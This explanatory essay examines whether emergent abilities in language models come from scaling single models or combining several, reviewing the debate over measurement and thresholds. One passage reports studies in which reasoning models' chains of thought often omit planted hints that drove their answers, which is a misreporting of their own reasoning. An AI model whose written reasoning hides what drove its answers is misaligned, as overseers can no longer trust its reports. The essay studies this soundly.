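# Where emergent capabilities in language models come from: scaling one model or combining several

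## The question, and what counts as one model

Emergent capabilities are abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. The phrase spread after 2022, when a group of researchers, mainly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while large ones did well. People have argued since then about how sudden these gains are and how worrying they are. Developers no longer rely on size alone. They also have several models, or many copies of one model, work on the same problem, and such a group might do things that none of its members can. A new ability could therefore come from the individual model or from the combination, and which source matters more affects where most of the danger from AI lies.

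### Models, size and compute

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It runs on a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that use stored numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token of some real text, and an algorithm calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, then adjusts them all slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the network can write stories, solve some mathematical problems and produce computer code, without anyone having programmed facts or grammar into it.

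The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, so a "13B" model has 13 billion of them. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Inference compute is the amount of arithmetic used to run the trained model. A user can increase it without changing any parameters, by letting the model reason at greater length or make more attempts.

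Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Averaging this over a large body of text gives one number for the whole model. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how that number falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that more training could still remove. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the term popular, notes that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. But because loss is an average over everything in the text, a developer can forecast it well and still not know whether the next model will be able to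 add three-digit numbers.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action.

### Three meanings of emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They describe a graph of test score against training compute in which the score stays near the level of random guessing until some threshold and then rises well above chance, as GPT-3's score on small arithmetic problems did at 13 billion parameters. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the curve of the smaller models. This is the scale sense of emergence, and "emergent ability" on its own refers to it.

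CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the definition doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Read literally, the definition would cover skills that build up gradually, such as those that professional basketball players have but lacked at age five.

Wei and colleagues treat a model's scale as a mixture of training compute, parameters and training data, and they concede that no single number captures it. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used similar training compute. The threshold for an ability can also change, since better training data may let a smaller model acquire it. A claim that an ability needs 100 billion parameters therefore applies only to one family of models trained in one way.

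The idea of emergence is older than language models. Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from Jacob Steinhardt's post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), which describes emergence as qualitative change caused by a quantitative increase in scale. Steinhardt included gradual changes and used a separate term, "phase transition", for sharp ones. He drew on the physics essay *More Is Different* (1972), in which Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that someone who knew those laws could therefore reconstruct the behaviour of large, complicated things.

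One of Anderson's examples shows the effect of changing only a molecule's size. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its handedness. His other examples concern what a very large number of parts can do together. Superconductivity is a property of the bulk metal, and physicists took 30 years to explain it even though they already had every law they needed.

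Those bulk examples lead to another meaning of emergence, which compares a whole with its parts. In *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, so a property is emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts do not. Shininess is emergent because a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. Mass and volume are not emergent, because the total is just the sum over the parts. For language models, system-level emergence is an ability that a group of models has and none of its members has alone. More of the same ability does not count, just as mass does not. A hundred models that can each translate a page will translate a hundred pages in the time one model takes to translate one, which is useful and possibly dangerous but not emergent.

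In Anderson's physics, comparing a large system with a small one also compares a whole with its parts, since a bigger piece of metal is just more atoms of the same metal. This is not true of machine learning, where a 70-billion-parameter model does not contain ten 7-billion-parameter models. Its developer ordinarily trains the whole network from random numbers, and its parts are parameters, which have essentially no abilities of their own. Evidence that a larger model can do something new therefore does not show what ten smaller ones could do together.

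"Emergent" also has a much wider meaning. On CSET's account, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because engineers design only the network's structure and training algorithm, and the abilities result from training. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), a post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a similar definition by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, under which behaviour is emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The post objects that this better describes self-organising systems in general. The wider usage is legitimate, but it cannot separate abilities that need scale from those that do not, because it makes a tiny model's spelling as emergent as a huge model's programming.

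### An argument about danger

The two narrower senses meet in an argument about risk:

1. Some capabilities appear only in larger individual models.
2. Combining smaller models does not produce those capabilities.
3. Therefore the danger from AI lies mainly in larger single models.

This view is appealing because it would narrow what regulators and safety teams have to watch. If dangerous abilities appear without warning as models get larger, the training of very large models needs the most attention. CSET gives the example of models suddenly becoming able, at a certain scale, to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than a predictable improvement. And if no combination of small models can produce these abilities, regulators and safety teams can leave small models mostly alone.

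The first premise is true if even one well-established ability is missing below some size. The second is a much stronger claim. It says that no arrangement of smaller models can produce the ability, so one working arrangement refutes it for that ability. It is also vague until someone fixes how much total compute the small models may use, because a claim about ten small models is different from a claim about ten million.

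Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the abilities that require size include the dangerous ones and combining models doesn't create comparable dangers of its own. The premises also don't cover combinations of *large* models.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an opinion essay by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), calls the vision of a single titanic machine mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect powerful AI to grow the way cities and institutions do, out of many interacting agents and people, and they warn that fear of one colossal system leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They base this partly on the claim that apparently single models already contain societies, but whether that is true depends on what counts as one model.

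### One model or several

A single model is one set of parameters, trained together and used in one run. A combination is several models, or several runs of one model, that contribute to one result. In an ensemble, the members work independently, and then their outputs are averaged or voted on, or one is selected. In an agent team, the members are agents that exchange information while they work. A swarm is a very large agent team.

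These definitions deal with most systems easily. A few are awkward.

A mixture-of-experts model counts as one model. Its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. One training process shapes the experts and the router together. An expert can't be used alone, because it takes in and gives out lists of internal numbers instead of text, so there is no separate performance to compare with that of the whole model. The size of a mixture-of-experts model is harder to state. Wei and colleagues observe that these models have more parameters for a given amount of compute than dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be much larger than a dense one by parameter count but equal to it by training compute.

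Now take one ordinary model and ask it the same question a hundred times. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the answers will differ. There is only one set of parameters, but a hundred lines of work feed one result, and that makes it a combination: an ensemble of copies. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then

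1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, this comes to 63%. With *p* at one in a million it is 0.01%, and with *p* at zero it is zero. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would score so close to zero on most graphs that a reader would call the ability absent, yet the same model sampled a hundred times would appear to have it. Some of what looks like system-level emergence may only be repeated sampling exposing an ability the model already had at a low rate.

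Something also has to pick the right answer from the hundred. For some tasks a verifier can do this, which is a program or test that scores a proposed solution without human judgment. Without a verifier, the usual fallback is a vote, which fails when the most common answer is wrong. Whether voting helps can also depend on model size. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning from one model and keeps the most frequent answer. Wei and colleagues list it among the techniques that begin to help only at scale, in this case at 68 billion parameters in Google's LaMDA family.

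Repeated attempts alone can improve results a lot, so the result of *k* agents that communicate (team@k) should be compared with the best result of *k* agents that don't (best@k). Only the difference between them shows what communication added. When either is compared with a single model, both sides should have the same budget of tokens, model calls, time or money. Otherwise, a win for the group may only mean that it used more compute.

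In some systems, a large model splits up a task, hands the pieces to small models and assembles the results. This is a combination, but it should count as one with large components, because the large model may be supplying the ability in question. If the large model could have done the whole task alone at a higher price, the combination saves money but is not evidence of what small models can do. The useful experiment is to replace the large model with another small one and see whether the system still has the ability.

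Thousands of copies of one large model count as a combination, though this is the case people most often misclassify. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start new copies of themselves, assign the copies different subtasks and then recombine the results. All the copies share the same parameters, so the developer trains the model only once, and each further copy requires only inference compute. A dramatic result from such a swarm is evidence about combining large models, and does not show that small models would do the same. To attribute the result to the combination, someone must also show that a single copy with the same budget fails.

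### Reasoning that reads like a conversation

The hardest case is a single model whose output looks like a conversation among several speakers. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out a long chain of thought before they reply. These chains often read like an argument among colleagues, with a proposal, an objection and later a resolution. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, call this pattern a "society of thought" and argue that it helps explain why such models reason well.

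They collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They paired each of two reasoning models with a conventional chat model built on the same base: DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B (32 billion) with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in every text: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's and better with those of a second language model.

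Kim and colleagues compared the models on the same problems, adjusting for the length of the text. Question-and-answer passages were more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3 by about 35 percentage points, shifts of perspective by 21, and reconciliation by 19. For QwQ-32B, all four gaps were between 29 and 46 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 kept interrupting itself with corrections, while DeepSeek-V3 didn't correct itself and got the wrong answer.

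Size did not explain the pattern, since chat models with 8, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters all showed little of it. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the same size, so the difference between them comes from the later training. This matters for the premise about larger models because two models of the same size can behave very differently on hard problems.

To test whether the conversational style itself improves performance, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in dialogue. They then strengthened that feature while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic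 on a few given numbers. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%, and strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicting perspectives became more common although the training didn't reward them. Models first trained on sample dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 150 training steps, a small Llama model scored 40% if it had started with dialogues and 18% if it had started with monologues. A Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained Qwen model.

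This is good evidence that a habit of questioning and objecting helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that a society is present. Kim and colleagues checked their judge on transcripts of 1,196 real debates, where its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true number (0.86). Because those transcripts did have several speakers, the check shows that the judge can count people in a debate but leaves open whether a text from one source contains more than one reasoner. The surprise feature also made the small model check its own work far more often, adding almost six checks per text. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for only the smaller part of the gain. Still, a single reasoner who says "wait" and looks again would be hard to distinguish from two reasoners who disagree. Kim and colleagues decline to take sides on whether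 the texts record a discussion within a group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

Evans and colleagues are less careful in their essay than the study is, although Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both. They claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 on hard reasoning tasks. But the interventions were on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, mostly playing an arithmetic game. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B themselves is correlational.

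Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of what happens inside a model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted hints in questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using them. Models including DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven the answer, and the models acknowledged some kinds of hint only about 25% of the time. Other work it cites found models that settled on an answer early and then kept producing text that looked like deliberation. The steering experiment partly addresses this problem, since changing the conversational feature changed the results, but only for the small distilled model.

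None of these experiments had separate models interact. When DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought, one set of parameters is producing one line of work, so it counts as a single model even if a reader hears several voices in it. If the finding bears on combining models at all, an exchange of views seems to be useful, which is encouraging for people who build teams of agents, but a single model also seems able to produce that exchange by itself, which may make the team unnecessary.

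### Small or large, alone or combined

Two distinctions cover all the cases: whether the components are small or large, and whether they work alone or in combination. A component is small for a given ability if it is below the size at which models of its family acquire that ability, and large otherwise. A combination counts as large if any of its components is large.

The first premise compares the two cells under "Alone" in the table below. The second is that small components in combination do not reach what one large model can do. Neither premise covers large components in combination, which include the swarm of copies, yet the conclusion ranks single models above everything else as a source of danger.

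| | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| **Small components** | One small model in one line of work. First premise: the ability is absent. | A hundred samples from a small model; ensembles and agent teams of small models. Second premise: the ability is still absent. |
| **Large components** | One large model in one line of work, including a mixture-of-experts model or a reasoning model with a "society of thought". First premise: the ability is present. | A hundred samples from a large model; a large planner with small workers; a swarm of copies of a large model. Neither premise applies. |

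## Abilities that appear as models grow, and the dispute over measurement

The claim that some capabilities appear only in larger models is based mostly on graphs of test scores. People conclude from these graphs that large models can do tasks small ones can't, that the abilities arrive suddenly, and that nobody can predict when. These are separate claims, since an ability can build up gradually and still be missing from every small model. The argument about danger depends only on the first claim, but most of the dispute since 2022 has been about the other two.

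### Where small models only guess

Wei and colleagues surveyed published results instead of training their own models. Their examples of basic tasks come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The tests use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model answers without any change to its parameters.

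Many of the tasks come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. One covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Models at around the same scale also began to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. Another widely used test, MMLU, consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so guessing gives 25%. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

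The scale at which an ability appeared differs enormously between tasks:

| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7 billion | 1 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
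| Truthful answers to questions that invite falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The highest figure for training compute is nearly 30,000 times the lowest, so an ability can emerge in a model small enough to run on a phone.

The Word in Context test shows how hard it was to predict the effects of scale. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on the standard version. Its developers suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which has the same left-to-right design, later scored above chance, but only in its 540-billion-parameter version.

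Wei and colleagues also report evidence that size isn't the only factor. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near chance. That version of PaLM also used less training compute. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from PaLM's training data, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or from details of its design, such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because that would cost too much.

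The model size needed for following instructions also fell quickly. Developers teach this skill by finetuning, or training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In the first study that Wei and colleagues cite, finetuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only those with 68 billion or more. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

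### Scoring that gives no credit for near misses

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University, argued that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. A model may improve steadily at predicting each token as it grows, while its score on an all-or-nothing measure stays near zero and then rises sharply.

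Suppose the answer to a problem is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match, the usual score for arithmetic, gives a point only if all five tokens are right, which happens with probability *p*^5. A score that counts the wrong tokens gives partial credit.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Exact match |
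|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next. Exact match barely changes between the first two rows but rises 42 points between the last two. If each row were a larger model, a graph of exact match would seem to show a sudden new ability, even though the number of wrong tokens would fall in a straight line.

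Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. They assume, for illustration, that the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, so that loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α* with *c* a positive constant and *α* negative. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting all *k* tokens of an answer right is

e^(−*k* × loss).

A model needs one fifth of the loss per token to do as well on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer. It must therefore be much larger to get long answers right, even though loss falls smoothly as models grow. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors aren't, but they only need the formula to give curves of roughly the right shape.

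Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A model scores the point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.40 to 0.49 earns nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the whole point.

A small test can also hide a weak ability. The model in the second row of the table gets about one answer in 400 exactly right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test more than three-quarters of the time.

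Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on the four GPT-3 models that the public could then query, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped abruptly as models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

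Most other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to the published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family. In Wei's hand-annotated list, two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. LaMDA's outputs were available, and its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

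The figure of 5 out of 39 metrics is a poor guide to how many tasks show emergence, because the 39 include five different scores for gender bias and stereotypes, which can't apply to tasks such as arithmetic. The figure of 92% is more informative, but it would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. Rescoring the same outputs gives much better evidence, because only the metric changes.

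The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. They got a similar result by requiring a model to classify every handwritten character in a sequence correctly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes in its account of the work that vision researchers don't normally use such harsh metrics. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model, so the GPT-3 results matter more.

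Wei and colleagues had noticed part of the problem a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But they said this doesn't explain why the scores eventually rise sharply or let anyone predict when they will.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and they say that nothing in their paper should suggest that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their argument is about the shape of the curve that plots performance against model size. The smaller models still lack the ability, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program that almost runs may be useless. But even a success rate of one in 400 matters for combining models, because a thousand independent attempts would include a correct answer about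 92% of the time, and a verifier could then pick it out.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps in performance remain even under a smooth metric, so scoring doesn't explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens each, and Du and colleagues tested copies saved throughout training. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens each.

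"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models of three sizes by their loss. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained more briefly. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, the models improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

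The 6-billion-parameter models show why loss was the more useful measure. Those trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer remained near chance on the four hard tests, but the one trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above chance. The extra text brought its loss below the threshold without any increase in parameters.

This can also explain why earlier studies saw thresholds in size. If the amount of training data is fixed, a typical scaling law has the form

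loss = *E* + (*N*₀/*N*)^*a*,

where *E* is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model, and *N*₀ and *a* are positive constants. Suppose an ability appears once the loss falls below some value *T*. Solving for the number of parameters gives

*N* = *N*₀ / (*T* − *E*)^(1/*a*).

On some tasks, models score at chance below a certain size and improve above it. The size at which they start to improve changes with the amount of training data.

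To test the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues plotted two smooth metrics for MMLU and C-Eval. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed at the level of guessing until about the same loss and then began to rise. The second, the Brier score, improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But a model can improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability more evenly, without getting any better at identifying the correct option. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that puts 25% on each gets 0.75. The models in the study didn't beat 0.75 until they crossed the threshold.

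The evidence for a real threshold is therefore good on these two exams. It is weaker for mathematics, because Du and colleagues did not repeat the test with smooth metrics on GSM8K. Past the threshold, scores climb gradually rather than jumping from failure to mastery. The threshold loss of 2.2 also can't be applied to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

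### The same size with different luck

Most scaling graphs show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and Zhao and colleagues then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 training runs split into models that added the longer numbers fairly well and models that mostly failed, with few in between. Someone who followed a single seed across model sizes could therefore see a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed. For a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues plotted one seed of each kind from the same experiment.

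Zhao and colleagues found that the most common result jumped sharply at a certain model size. The share of successful runs, which they defined as those with more than 20% accuracy, rose much more gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But there was also a real minimum depth. One-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never handled longer ones, however wide the models were. As depth increased, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well before most runs succeeded.

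The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth metric, the loss on the token in each answer that the model had predicted worst. This loss changes continuously and still reflects whether the whole answer is likely to be right.

Repeating this with large language models would be very expensive, so they approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models again on news text mixed with varying shares of MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some of the smaller models scored near 0% and others scored 25% or higher, while all the larger models scored around or above 25%. Raising the share of MMLU questions above 20% brought the smaller models up to that level too.

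An accuracy near 0% is worse than guessing, so the model hadn't learned to answer with one of the option letters. Much of the split came from whether models had learned the test's format, although those that scored above 25% had also recovered some knowledge of the subjects. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge, but it is a useful warning about MMLU, which researchers on both sides of the dispute rely on.

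A grammar experiment avoids the problem. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one based on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they didn't apply either rule consistently. The six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

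These results are in some tension with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well. In the Qwen experiment, the overall training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results split into two. Both findings can hold if loss predicts performance well over most of the range and luck matters most near a threshold. Du and colleagues trained few models at each setting, so they had little chance of seeing such a split. Zhao and colleagues, however, worked with small models and partial retraining, and nobody knows how often two complete training runs of a very large model would differ this way.

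### Finding an ability before it appears

A model that fails at a task when only prompted may do better after finetuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this effect to forecast abilities that prompted models did not yet have (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024).

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested the open OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved during training. It used four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense called CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. With few-shot prompting, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at or close to chance on all four, while the two larger models rose above chance before the end of training. After finetuning on a task, the models began to improve at a higher loss, so weaker models already showed some ability. With more finetuning examples,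 even weaker models did.

Snell and colleagues described each curve with a simple formula:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*.

The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, and from there it rises in a straight line. (This *E* is the point of emergence, not the irreducible loss in the scaling law above.) They then fitted a second formula for how *E* changes with the number of finetuning examples *D*:

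*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants to be fitted. Finally they followed the fitted curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which the ability will appear without any finetuning.

They fitted the formulas only to the 3-billion-parameter models and checked the forecasts against the larger ones. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early they could have made the forecasts, they repeated the fit without the best of the small models. The MMLU forecast still worked when the first model with the ability needed 4.3 times as much training compute as any model used in the fit. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

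They also made a forecast they couldn't check, for a harder benchmark of programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

This only slightly weakens the claim that emergent abilities can't be predicted. A fourfold lead in compute is short compared with the 1,000-fold forecasts that Snell and colleagues cite for abilities that smaller models already show to some degree. Their method also needs training examples for the ability, so somebody has to suspect the ability first, and the method may not work for agents that must combine many skills.

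It is also unclear whether finetuning brings out something the small model had already learned or teaches it the task, and Snell and colleagues leave this open. If the ability is already there, the usual tests make small models look weaker than they are, and a specialised small model might do what a general model can do only when it is much larger. A group of specialists could then have abilities that a group of identical general models would lack, which would matter for the premise about combinations.

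### Which of the three claims survive

The claim that abilities appear with scale still holds if "scale" means more than the number of parameters. Du and colleagues found that models performed at chance until their loss was low enough, Zhao and colleagues found that some networks were too shallow to learn a task at all, and GPT-3's smallest model is still poor at arithmetic when its answers are rescored. But no ability appears at a fixed model size. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

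Poorly chosen training settings can also make small models perform worse than they could. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 4 and 268 million parameters under many different settings, such as learning rates. They couldn't fit a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Good settings were rarer for small models. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. These models are far smaller than the ones in the emergence debate, but a comparison that gives every size the same light tuning tends to favour the large ones.

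The evidence only partly supports the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Most of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came from exact-match scoring. On MMLU, a threshold remains under smooth metrics, but the score curves upwards there rather than jumping. An individual training run can go from failure to success between one model size and the next, while the chance of success across many runs rises gradually. A researcher with only one model at each size can't tell whether a jump reflects a sudden change or a gradual rise in the chance of success. Finding out what changes inside the network at such a point requires evidence other than test scores.

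The claim that abilities emerge unpredictably is better supported than the claim that they emerge suddenly. Developers can forecast loss well, and Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their training data is the same. But a loss forecast helps predict an ability only if someone already knows what loss that ability requires. Lourie and colleagues also report an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and they conclude that better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. An ability can appear gradually and still be a surprise if nobody tested for it. For anyone who hopes to be warned of dangerous abilities, predictability matters more than how steeply performance rises.

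### Benchmark gains in 2026

Scores on several hard benchmarks rose sharply in 2026. The newest systems can do things that earlier ones couldn't, but these gains cannot be credited to scale alone. The leading developers do not publish the number of parameters or the training compute of their best models, so outsiders can't plot the models' scores against scale, as Wei and colleagues' survey did for earlier models. They can't use loss instead, because developers rarely publish it and it wouldn't be comparable between companies with different training data. A new model may be larger than its predecessor, but it may also have better data, more training in reasoning, more inference compute for each problem or better software around it. Any of these could raise a score from near zero.

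## Why a larger model learns what a smaller one does not

Developers keep the details of their best models private, but researchers can compare open models of several sizes to see which tasks each size learns. Two studies from 2026 found different obstacles for small models. In one, common tasks used up the network's capacity and left none for rare tasks. In the other, small networks were slower and less likely to learn which earlier words to use. More training or a luckier start can overcome the second obstacle, but neither adds capacity.

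### What extra data can make up for

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the usual scaling law for loss:

L(*N*, *D*) = L₀ + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. More text shrinks only the third term, so a small model with unlimited text still has a loss of L₀ + *A*/*N*^*α*.

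Huang and colleagues call a large model's advantage "learnable via data scaling" if a smaller model could match the larger one's loss with enough text, and "learnable via model scaling" if it could not do so even with unlimited text.

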